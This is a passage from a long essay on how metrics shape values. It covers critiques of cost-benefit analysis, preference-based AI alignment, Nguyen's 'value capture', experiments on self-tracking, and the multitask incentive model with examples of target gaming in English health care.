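Steven Kelman, who taught public policy at Harvard, made a general moral case against such calculations in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique*, published in the magazine *Regulation* in 1981. Cost-benefit analysis expresses the effects of a policy in money and recommends the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. Kelman first objected that an action can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits, because people have rights and duties as well as interests. If workers have a right not to breathe poison, for example,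 a government does not have to show that the benefits of clean air exceed the costs.

Kelman also objected to how economists price things that nobody sells. They may estimate the value of quiet from the lower price of houses near airports, or the value of safety from the higher wages in dangerous jobs. But people who buy noisy houses probably mind noise less than others do. People would also sometimes pay far less for something than they would demand to give it up. A family with $1,000 to spare cannot pay more than that to keep a factory away, yet it might refuse $100,000 to let one in. And he thought pricing some things lowers their value, because declaring something "not for sale" is one way to show how much it matters.

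Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, replied in the same magazine that cost-benefit analysis is needed only when society has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. Money is only a way to keep track of what people go without to have clean air. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the method values nothing but money. It also challenges Kelman's first objection, because one person's right to safety can compete with another's for the same budget. But Solow's reply shows only that there is a trade-off, not that there is a correct price at which to make it.

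Better data could partly address Kelman's worry about noisy houses, and economists can try to correct for the kind of people who live near airports. The gap between what people would pay for clean air and what they would accept to give it up is harder to remove. Analysts have to choose which of the two amounts to use, and the choice depends on whether a family already has a right to clean air.

### How counting changed the goal

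Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can say that they could also count rights and dignity, and Bueno de Mesquita agrees in his Boston Review essay. Analysts could, for instance, look for the policy with the highest total welfare among those that keep any two people's welfare within 10% of each other. But he argues that they seldom do this kind of thing.

On one account, policy analysts first committed to quantifying because it seemed essential to rigour. Consequences were the obvious thing to quantify, and material ones such as income and health were the easiest because analysts could estimate what people would pay for them. Analysts left out rights, duties and fairness because these are hard to price. Quantifying therefore led them to a crude form of utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing.

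His example is the Summers memo on moving polluting industry to low-wage countries. The memo measured the cost of harmful pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death. Those losses are smallest where wages are lowest, so it called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable".

Suppose a rich town would pay $10 million to avoid a load of waste, and a poor town would pay $1 million. Moving the waste from the rich town to the poor one then raises total welfare, measured by what people would pay, by $9 million. Yet the poor town's figure may be low only because its people have less money, and they may suffer just as much from any illness the waste causes. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the claim about the total is probably correct. He objects that a higher total makes a policy good only if nothing else matters, and that the memo presented this moral assumption as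 economics.

The best defence of the memo, he says, is that the rich could pay the poor to take the waste. A payment of $2 million would leave both towns better off. But the memo did not mention compensation, and the calculation did not require it, since a payment from one town to the other leaves the total unchanged.

Bueno de Mesquita sees the same process in how governments treat future generations. If analysts counted everyone equally, the benefits to all the people yet to be born would outweigh everything else, making it impossible to compare one long-term policy with another. So analysts discount future benefits, as Tengs and her colleagues did. If a benefit loses a tenth of its value every year, a policy guaranteed to save a billion people in 200 years is worth just under $5 million today, and by that calculation the government should refuse to spend $10 million on it. He thinks analysts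 discount future people because they couldn't compare policies otherwise, and that ethics had little to do with it.

One memo and one accounting practice cannot show how a whole profession acquired its values, and some of its members may have been utilitarians before they started quantifying. Quantification also need not rely on what people can afford to pay, since some charities publish their own moral weights. But those charities still count only outcomes, which fits his claim that using numbers favours theories about consequences.

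### What a recorded choice leaves out

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, uses a metric of this kind. Researchers show people two answers from a model, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

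The way they chose the papers probably raised the last two figures. They started from four influential papers closely tied to training on human preferences and collected later work that cited them. Classifying the papers also required judgement. Readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 75% on whether it defined them. And a researcher may train on preferences because nothing better is available, without believing that they capture human values. Still, it is hard to check a proxy against an undefined value, and most of the papers leave values undefined, even after a generous allowance for disagreement between readers.

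Wang argues that preference data cannot reveal hard cases. Suppose someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon from the start, found the choice hard and picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or found it hard and come to prefer Lisbon after more thought. The record is the same in all three cases. A "no preference" button would not separate hard cases from equality or uncertainty either, unless the people pressing it could tell these apart. Repeating the choice with a slightly better offer from Barcelona might expose a true tie, but the improvement could fail to sway someone who was merely unsure, just as it could fail to sway someone facing a hard case.

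Recorded choices also omit reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make their disagreement look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that record why people care about something, but describe their proposal as still mostly theoretical.

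Wang suggests a way for software to detect hard cases. An AI agent could contain several scoring formulas with slightly different but defensible weights, and act only when they all rank the same option first. Otherwise, it would classify the choice as hard. This procedure works like the table of careers, and a small pay rise would not resolve the disagreement. Wang presents it as a concept and has not tested it. It would be slower and more expensive than a single formula, and a self-driving car could not stop to consult someone at every hard choice. Engineers would also have to choose a range of defensible weights instead of a single number for each.

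### Choosing without a scale

The main reply to all these arguments is that a designer has to choose anyway. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), which takes from Berlin the view that there are no correct weights, accepts that this is a difficulty. Software can keep a list of options that no other option beats on every count, but it eventually has to act on one of them. Spizzirri sees three ways to choose: an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick, or a human decision each time, which would be impractical on a large scale.

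People can choose between options without a common scale. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. The second is possible even when the ranking is incomplete. The would-be lawyer can reject the inferior version of each career, then take either of the two that remain, and nobody could show that she chose wrongly. Broome makes a similar point about Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starved between two piles of hay because neither was better. The donkey was wrong to think it needed a reason to prefer one pile.

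Researchers have compared policies for sharing donated livers without putting their effects on a common scale. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs travel further and for longer. As Wang describes it, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules and recorded deaths, regional differences and distance separately. They could discard any rule that did worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers, without deciding how many deaths a reduction in regional differences was worth.

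The same reasoning limits the hidden-weight argument. Buying the factory filter instead of crash barriers was a mistake if only years of life were at stake. That comparison needs no exchange rate because both options are measured in the same unit. If a right was also at stake, the choice does not prove an error.

Software that ranks thousands of posts an hour does need a formula with weights. Suppose a feed team thinks any weight from 2 to 4 on a comment is defensible. Of the two posts described earlier, A ranks first at a weight of 2 and B at a weight of 4. The team can settle on 3.5 so that its decisions are consistent and users know what to expect, much as a country settles on a speed limit. Economists can describe any sufficiently consistent set of choices by giving each option a number, so the team's decisions will look as though they came from a scale. But 3.5 would be a rule the team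 adopted, and no amount of click data could show that it was more accurate than 3. The team would have to defend the rule by explaining who chose it and why.

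## The case that metrics take over the values of those who use them

A feed team that gives comments a weight of 3.5 can change the rule when it stops producing good conversation. But the team will do so only if its members still want good conversation rather than more comments. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that people who work with metrics often come to want what the metric measures instead of their original goal, usually without deciding to.

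Nguyen opens with a relative who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, opera and slow dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they had ever concluded that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Walking was the only thing they had a score for. The Fitbits may well have counted steps perfectly, so better measurement would not have solved the problem.

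### What counts as value capture

Nguyen calls this value capture, and says it happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

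The definition covers people who replace a value they already held and people who never form their own because adopting a ready-made one is easier. It also covers groups, such as a philosophy department that agrees it cares most about students' curiosity but still makes everyday decisions by their evaluation scores.

Nguyen says a ranking took over his own values. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls entering the field for questions about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status, and he became obsessed with moving up the list. The top journals mostly published technical work on narrow problems, so he wrote papers that bored him. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, nobody had told him to care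 about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He nearly left the profession.

Nguyen accepts that all values come from outside, since people learn what to care about from parents, teachers and friends, but he says what matters is what people do with a value once they have it. A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz improvisation, and he then spent years finding out what moved him in the music. He thinks she would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers exactly ten years later.

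This reply depends heavily on the word "unmodified" in the third condition. Many people who wear a step counter adjust the target a little, perhaps from 10,000 steps to 7,000, and Nguyen doesn't say how much adjustment is enough to escape capture.

### Keeping a proxy under control

Nguyen does not object to using metrics as rough guides. Suppose someone wants to feel capable and at ease in their body after years at a laptop. That goal is hard to act on from day to day, so they buy a Fitbit and aim for a number of steps. A few months later they ask whether they feel better and move more easily. If not, they drop the target or add others. They may have chased steps every day, but they kept the proxy under control because they judged it by what they originally wanted.

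People can also control how they use a metric when it has real consequences. A student who wants to work on immigration reform may need the influence that comes with a prestigious law school. She can treat a school's rank as one advantage and choose a somewhat lower-ranked school that teaches activism well.

In what Nguyen calls application capture, people keep their stated values but judge success by the metric. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges her articles by how often they are cited, and then writes more like the highly cited ones. Accounting researchers call a similar mistake among managers surrogation: they start to treat the measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy.

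Application capture is hard to detect because asking people what they value will not reveal it. A feed team could have "good conversation" in its mission statement and believe in it, while every weekly meeting starts and ends with the number of comments. An outsider would have to look for times when the number rose and the team still decided things had got worse. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe how they started using a Fitbit just as an aid to health or happiness, and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

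### The tailoring argument

Explaining what is wrong with value capture is harder than it looks, especially when people agree to it. Nguyen considers three possible harms. People may lose control over their own values, explicit formulas may be too crude to express what people care about, and standardised values may fit individuals badly. He develops the third and is undecided about the first. He argued in an early version of his paper that value capture violates autonomy, but dropped that argument after reading feminist philosophers and others on how much social relationships shape even an autonomous person's values.

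Nguyen's tailoring argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people learn what to care about. On this account, people try a goal for a while and notice how life goes under it, rather than working out their goals from a definition of the good life. Interest and pleasure suggest that the goal suits them, and boredom or dread suggests that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first pursued the usual goal of managing harder and harder climbs, and he was miserable and felt inadequate. He then began to look for elegant climbs and tried to move through them with control, and he came home from trips rested and happy.

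Groups can adjust their values in the same way. The urban writer Jane Jacobs observed that people in dense cities protect one another's privacy by avoiding needless eye contact and staying out of conversations they overhear. This might seem cold in a village, but constant friendliness would exhaust everyone in a crowded city.

If people live better when they can adjust their values to experience, then adopting a fixed value has a drawback. A person can accept or reject an institution's metric as their own goal, but cannot change how a Fitbit counts steps or how a magazine ranks universities. Nguyen compares this to clicking "agree" on a software licence.

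The argument is about consequences, so it depends on the factual claim that tailored values make lives go better. Nguyen supports this claim with examples, most of them from his own life. People can also misread the feedback. Piano scales are dull for months before they bring results, and a beginner who takes boredom as a sign of a bad fit may give up something they would have come to love. A fixed outside standard, such as a graded exam, might keep them practicing. This suggests that tailoring works best for people who already know an activity fairly well.

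### What the acre leaves out

Nguyen doubts that even a better metric than step counts or rankings would be safe to adopt as a personal value, because the features that make a metric useful to a large institution also make it a poor fit for a person. He draws on *Trust in Numbers* (1995) by the historian Theodore Porter.

People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so its area varied from place to place. An acre is a fixed area. Suppose a family needs 40 acres in a fertile valley but 120 acres on dry upland. If a king gives one soldier a hide in the valley and another a hide on the upland, each can feed one family. If he gives them 80 acres each instead, the soldier in the valley can feed two families and the soldier on the upland can feed two-thirds of one.

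The hide seems the better measure for paying soldiers fairly. But only people who know the soil, the weather and the movements of game can say how large a hide is in a particular valley, so a distant official cannot administer it. Anyone with a measuring chain can check an acre. In Porter's account, as Nguyen summarises it, centralising governments therefore move from measures like the hide to measures like the acre, losing information about what the land can support in exchange for a number that means the same everywhere.

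Porter did not conclude that quantifying is always bad, and the acre has merits. A measure that depends on local judgement also lets local officials favour their friends in ways an outsider could hardly detect. Nguyen argues that none of these merits helps a family decide whether it has enough land.

Grades work in much the same way. A teacher's written comments can praise an essay's originality and criticise its structure, and can advise a future nurse differently from a future journalist. An admissions officer cannot sort thousands of such comments in a spreadsheet, but can sort grade averages in seconds. In a history of American grading, Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt argue that standard grades spread because administrators and employers needed something they could read quickly. A student who judges her learning by her grade average has adopted a measure designed for other readers.

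### Law schools and the Human Development Index

Nguyen's favourite evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the law school rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers, some emphasised academic research, and some served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools, talked to people, and often had to ask themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

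The ranking formula gave the most weight to incoming students' grades and admission test scores and to graduates' employment rate. It gave no credit for serving a poor neighbourhood, so a school that put effort into this would drop in the rankings and then lose donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools eventually reorganised their admissions and teaching around the formula.

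Nguyen thinks the applicants were captured, but he doesn't count the schools as a clear case, because their administrators may have kept their old values and responded to pressure. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among prospective students and concluded that most seemed to care about rank directly. These students assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the ranking showed which school that was.

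This is suggestive, but it is hard to tell from online posts what someone ultimately values. Applicants who discuss admissions online may be unusually concerned with rank. Many also knew that employers looked at the rankings, so a student who talked only about rank may have been thinking about a job, as Nguyen accepts some were.

A case with weaker incentives would be better evidence, and he finds one in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind it also published a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and said clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to Merry, people largely ignored the report, while governments around the world became very keen to raise their rank, though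 no money or other concrete reward depended on it.

The absence of a reward rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but not all of them. A minister who doesn't care about the index may still want to avoid a headline about the country's falling rank.

### Why people take the numbers to heart

Nguyen offers several reasons why people often come to care about an institution's numbers, rather than just using them in reports and grant applications. One is cognitive fluency, the psychologists' term for how easy information feels to process. People are more inclined to believe a statement when it is familiar or printed in a clear typeface, though neither affects its truth. Numbers are familiar to almost everyone, so a rank of 14 may feel more trustworthy than an applicant's vague sense that she would be happy at another school.

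Metrics also make it easier to explain oneself. Nguyen yo-yos as a hobby, and 99% Invisible reports that he gets odd looks when he mentions it at dinner parties. He could spend all evening describing what he loves about it without getting it across, but everyone would understand if he said he was trying to break a record.

The third attraction is relief from hard choices. People must divide their time among children, work and hobbies without a common scale for comparing them. A person who decides that one measurable thing matters most no longer faces that conflict. Nguyen compares this relief to the pleasure of games, where players know exactly what they should be doing and how well they have done.

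He admits that metrics still take over his values after years of studying the subject. He worries about his nine-year-old's screen time, but that number doesn't distinguish an hour of pointless videos from an hour of building elaborate machines in Minecraft. His own screen time once rose sharply because he was comparing two translations of Kant on a tablet.

### Counting shapes, steps and pages

Psychologists can test part of this account by showing some people a count and hiding it from others. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments of this kind. Participants coloured simple shapes, walked or read, then rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7. No reward depended on how much they did.

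| Participants | Activity | Enjoyment without a visible count | Enjoyment with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 students | Colouring for 10 minutes | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| 95 students | Walking for a day | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| 100 students | Walking for a day | 5.21 | 4.47 |
| 310 students | Reading for 8 minutes | 5.97 | 5.19 |
| 236 online workers | Reading for 8 minutes | 5.64 | 5.27 |
| 66 students | Reading for 8 minutes | 5.37 | 4.68 |

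People who could see a count usually did more. In the first experiment, they coloured 8.68 shapes on average and the others coloured 6.91, but they used fewer colours and judges rated their drawings as less creative. Interruption alone does not seem to explain why they enjoyed the task less. In a follow-up with 160 people, half saw the number of shapes go up after each drawing and half saw a random letter change. Those who saw the number still enjoyed the task less.

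Etkin argues that enjoyment falls because a count directs attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. The best test of this is the study of 310 readers, in which some were first told that reading is fun, some that it is useful for learning, and some neither. The page count had a similar effect on those told neither, whose figures are in the table, and those told that reading is fun. Among those told that it is useful, enjoyment was slightly higher with the page count (5.57 against 5.18), a difference small enough to be chance.

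The page count also affected what people did after it was removed. When the online workers read for two more minutes without it, those who had seen it earlier read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the last experiment, 27% of those who could see a page count wanted to continue reading, compared with 48% of those who could not.

All six differences in enjoyment point the same way, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The effects on enjoyment in the first and fifth experiments narrowly missed that standard. For the choice to continue reading, Etkin reports a probability of 4%. But the percentages correspond to 9 of 33 people in one group and 16 of 33 in the other, and an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives about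 8%.

The walking results are also surprisingly large for the effect of a few glances at a counter. In the first walking experiment, the typical step count (the geometric mean) was about 2.6 times as high among students who could see their pedometers as among those who could not. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the six experiments.

Even if the results hold up, they show something different from value capture. Someone captured by a page count should want to read more pages, but Etkin's readers were more eager to stop. The experiments suggest that a number can make an activity less enjoyable without taking over anyone's values. The walking experiments also separate the effect of measuring people from the effect of showing them the number. Students in the control groups wore pedometers too, but with the lids taped shut. The researchers counted everyone's steps, and enjoyment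 fell only among the students who could look at their counts.

### Hard puzzles and keen cyclists

Colouring and walking are easy, so a count of either reveals little about a person's skill. Counts might work differently when a task is hard. In *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, Jin, Halvari and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with American adults, using riddles, maths problems and scrambled words. Some participants saw a running tally of their attempts and correct answers.

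In the maths experiment, which had 226 participants, the tally raised women's enjoyment from 4.17 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale. Men's enjoyment fell from 4.84 to 4.29, though the drop was not quite significant. Jin and colleagues argue that women tended to underestimate themselves and learned from the tally that they were doing better than they thought. Women had expected to solve fewer problems than men expected to, but they solved about as many.

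The third experiment, with 327 people, supports this explanation. The tally again raised women's enjoyment, from 4.03 to 4.73. But it had no clear effect on women who had just heard that they had outperformed 90% of participants, presumably because they already felt capable. Jin and colleagues often used a lenient test that counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves the p-value. Under the stricter two-sided test, the flattering message's influence on the tally's effect would not be statistically significant. Unlike Etkin's counters, the tally also showed how many answers were right.

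Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object to Etkin's methods more directly. They point out that Etkin had to pay people to take part, so the activities may not have been very enjoyable. They add that ten minutes of colouring is a poor guide to a lifelong pursuit. They also note that ratings varied more within each group than between the groups, which means many people may have been barely affected.

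The survey covered 34 committed cyclists, 16 at a training camp in Mallorca and 18 from a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer, a device that displays figures such as speed and distance. When asked whether it made cycling more enjoyable, the Mallorca group averaged 4.93 on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral, and the triathletes averaged 6.0.

The survey can't show that the devices caused the enjoyment. It had no comparison group, and anyone whose bike computer had ruined cycling for them would probably not have been at the training camp. Still, it does show that some people measure what they love for decades and go on loving it. Others lose interest in the numbers, and many seem to escape whatever influence step counts have on them by giving up the device. Stiglbauer et al. (2019) cite a 2014 commercial survey in which a third of users had abandoned their activity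 trackers within three months and more than half within a year and a half.

### When people choose to be captured

Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, where a buyer gets something quickly and cheaply but gives up having it made to fit. People buy Fitbits because the numbers will push them to walk, and if they know what they are getting, it can seem patronising to call the result a harm. But their consent doesn't make the values they take on fit them any better.

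Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how measuring an activity will affect their enjoyment of it. When Etkin offered 104 people a count of their steps, 88% wanted it, and the group predicted that counting would make walking more enjoyable. In the first walking experiment, students in the measurement group could refuse a pedometer, and only four did. Those who accepted one enjoyed walking less than the students with sealed pedometers.

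People seem to be selective about what they track. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) used surveys, field data and experiments with 8,101 people, and found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important, controllable and not very private. We would expect this from people who use metrics sensibly, but it also means that they attach numbers to the things they care about most, where letting a metric take over their values would do the most harm.

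The best argument for choosing capture is that it helps people with weak wills. Someone who has wanted to exercise for years and never managed it may be freer with a step count that gets them to do it. *Living by the numbers* (Pettinico and Milne, 2017) found that people expect to be more motivated when they can quantify their progress, but it measured only that expectation and could not show whether the motivation lasts. An additional study of 300 readers by Etkin also offers some support. A page count reduced enjoyment for people with no particular aim, but seemed to increase it slightly for those trying to read as many pages as possible.

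It can be hard to tell from outside whether a metric is helping someone or has taken over. *Acceptance of Commercially Available Wearable Activity Trackers Among Adults Aged Over 50* quotes a 62-year-old woman who ran up and down the stairs and danced with a grandchild to raise her count. Her husband said she was developing obsessive compulsive disorder. She called the tracker hugely motivating, and her osteoporosis gave her a good medical reason to keep moving. By Nguyen's account, the metric would have taken over if she kept climbing the stairs for the count even after they began to hurt her knees.

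### Games, jobs and *The Score*

In his 2026 book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, Nguyen asks why scores that make work miserable can make games wonderful. He answers that players control the score in a game. They adopt an arbitrary goal, such as collecting the most sheep, pursue it wholeheartedly for an evening, and drop it when the game ends. Many don't much care about winning, but take on the wish to win because it makes the struggle interesting. Nguyen says he gets bored beside a river in about a minute, but can concentrate for hours if he is trying to catch a trout.

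People can't easily drop an employer's score because, as Nguyen acknowledges, someone who ignores their performance targets may lose their job. He recommends keeping some ironic distance from metrics. A writer, for example, can treat subscribers as a means to communicate and be willing to give some of them up.

In *Book Review*, written for the site Board Game Beat, Martin (2026) complains that the subtitle of Nguyen's book promises self-help the book does not deliver. Near the end of the book, Nguyen writes that it is "incredibly hard" to stop playing somebody else's game and that he has no great answer. Martin also accuses him of frequent conflation in how he writes about games. The complaint about the subtitle is fair, but it does little to weaken the theory, since a diagnosis can be right even if no cure is available. It does show how much of the problem individual willpower cannot solve.

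Nguyen makes a more practical suggestion in his 2024 paper, which he calls value federalism. He thinks some values should be shared widely and others set locally, much as countries set some laws nationally and leave others to towns. Cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates require millions of people to pursue the same precise target, and the loss of local detail is worth accepting. The benefit of everyone sharing one definition of fitness or good music is much harder to see. Some quantities also lose less than others when standardised. Everyone counts deaths the same way, for example, but there is no agreed way to measure mental health.

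Designing one's own metric does not fully solve the problem. In a slightly fictionalised example from his university, Nguyen describes humanities staff who united to defend their departments against budget cuts. They settled on two targets, 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color among the staff. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work too, but they had no measure of creativity that a changing series of representatives could track for years. The staff chose these targets themselves, but working at that scale still left out something many of them valued.

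He has tried a small remedy himself. He realised that his students' grades were a powerful metric that he ran, so he let the students in a class on technology and design ethics design their own grading system and assignments. He thought the system was good, but cared more that the students had to argue about what grades and education are for.

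## The case for measuring without rewarding the measure

Most metrics at work carry rewards, and some critics think those rewards cause most of the harm. By contrast, nobody paid Etkin's readers for turning pages, and no money depended on the Human Development Index. These critics would have a school keep testing its pupils, because the results show teachers what a class hasn't understood, but they would not pay teachers according to those results.

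The best-known advocate of this view is Jerry Muller, a historian at the Catholic University of America. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Muller uses the term "metric fixation" for a set of beliefs that people keep holding even when the results are bad. They believe that standardised numbers can and should replace experienced judgement, that publishing the numbers keeps institutions honest, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them for their scores. Muller still thinks measurement can be useful, and part of his book is about when to use it.

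### Diagnosis and reward

In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) separates numbers that practitioners use to improve their own work from numbers that outsiders use to reward or punish them. A police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars has good reason to want accurate reports. If the department promotes officers for a low rate of major crime, some of them will record a serious offence as a minor one or leave it out.

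Surgeons can learn a lot by comparing their results with one another, but Muller argues that some turn away patients with complicated problems once the results are public. He therefore counts reputation as a reward, like a bonus, and is wary of showing some numbers to outsiders even when no money is involved.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the evidence on surgeons anecdotal, but they give a reason to expect such behaviour. If about 2% of patients die, a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year will average about two deaths, and one more raises the published death rate by half.

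Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of death records found that statistical monitoring could have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the threshold for suspicion, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The records were informative partly because he had not expected anyone to use them to monitor him.

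Muller traces the idea of paying public services by results to Robert Lowe, a British politician. In 1862, Lowe proposed that inspectors visit each school once a year and test every pupil in English and arithmetic. The school would lose a small sum for each pupil who failed or was absent. The critic Matthew Arnold, himself a school inspector, objected that children learn to read intelligently from a broad education, not from lessons aimed at a test. He also predicted that schools for the poor would lose money because their pupils were likely to miss the test or fail it.

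Muller's wish to restore judgement is harder to reconcile with the evidence that simple formulas often predict better than experts. But a manager can accept that evidence and still agree with him about rewards. The studies Meehl reviewed tested how well formulas predicted people's results, and accurate prediction doesn't justify tying anyone's salary to a formula.

### Why the best bonus can be zero

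Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why a smaller bonus or a more accurate measure may not fix these problems. One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the skills on the test. In the usual economic models, each worker had a single task, so a bonus could change only how hard they worked. When a worker has two tasks, a bonus also changes how they divide their effort.

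In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the results of one, perhaps with some error, but cannot measure the other at all. Pay depends on the measured result:

pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing the pay against the personal cost of the work. The employer anticipates that choice and looks for the bonus rate that leaves the most value after the costs. The best rate is zero if three assumptions hold:

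1. The personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other.
2. The worker is willing to work up to a certain point without any bonus.
3. The unmeasured task is essential, so the work is worth nothing if the worker neglects it completely.

Under a fixed wage, the worker puts in the hours they don't mind working. They have no reason to prefer either task, so they divide those hours as the employer asks. If the employer adds any bonus for the measured task, however small, the worker moves every hour to it, because both tasks are equally tiring but only one pays extra. The value of the work then falls to zero. A penalty on the measured result would make the worker abandon the measured task and work less overall.

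A more accurate measure of the first task would not change the answer. The employer would have to find a way to measure the second. This is a problem for people who want to fix metrics with better measurement, because organisations often improve the numbers they already have rather than measure something new.

Real workers rarely abandon part of a job completely, so a gentler example is useful. Suppose a teacher prepares lessons for ten hours a week, and the value of the preparation is:

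value = 2 × √(hours on tested skills × hours on everything else)

| Pay | Hours on tested skills | Hours on everything else | Total hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Small bonus | 7 | 4 | 11 | 10.6 |
| Large bonus | 11 | 1 | 12 | 6.6 |

The large bonus produces two more hours of work and more than doubles the time spent on tested skills, but the value falls by a third. A head teacher who looked only at test scores would think the bonus had succeeded. The loss comes from how the teacher divides the hours, since 12 hours split evenly would be worth 12. The teacher would have to keep about 2.7 of the 12 hours for everything else to match the value produced under the fixed wage.

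The small bonus does some good because it takes only one hour from the other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in such intermediate cases, the best bonus depends on the value of an extra hour on the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of discussion, a bonus makes sense only when the hour of preparation is worth more than the half-hour of discussion. The bonus should be larger if doing one task makes the other easier, and smaller if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, because part of the pay then depends on luck.

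Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories predict. Contracts for remodelling a home seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, though delays are common and easy to measure. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. A commercial buyer can usually specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work. But they acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design during construction and so make the original deadline meaningless.

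An employer can sometimes keep the bonus by splitting the job. The model implies that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. One teacher could teach basic skills while another taught writing and discussion at a different time of day. This works only if the tasks are separable, but a good class discussion often teaches basic skills too.

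The second assumption matters most for Muller's advice. Dropping the bonus makes sense if teachers will teach well for a fixed wage, but if they would do very little without it, the employer may have to keep it and accept some distortion.

### Diverted effort, gaming and false records

The model describes diverted effort, where people honestly do more of the measured work and less of something else. People can also game a measure by satisfying its rules in a way that defeats its purpose, or they can falsify the data. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" broadly enough to cover most of these problems, but each needs a different remedy.

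One English hospital met a target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. This diverted effort from follow-up patients to new ones, who did see a doctor sooner. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate.

Hospitals also had to find a bed within 12 hours for each patient admitted as an emergency. Some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Others made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. This was gaming, because the recorded times could be accurate while the patients were no better off.

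Inspectors found evidence that staff at a third of ambulance services had falsified response times, "correcting" them to bring them under an eight-minute limit. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines unevenly between about six and nine minutes. Some services instead had a sharp spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had changed slightly longer times to fall within the limit.

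An auditor can catch a false response time, and a stricter definition can stop a trolley from counting as a bed. Neither would have protected the eye patients, because the hospital could meet its target with accurate records and real appointments. To protect them, someone would have had to notice what had happened to their follow-up appointments.

Rewards can also discourage people from doing as well as they could. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so factory managers learned to beat the plan only slightly. A fixed target avoids that problem but gives organisations no reason to exceed it.

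### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the British government gave each health organisation in England a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of them key. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings and no direct rewards or sanctions for performance, so they can be compared with England.

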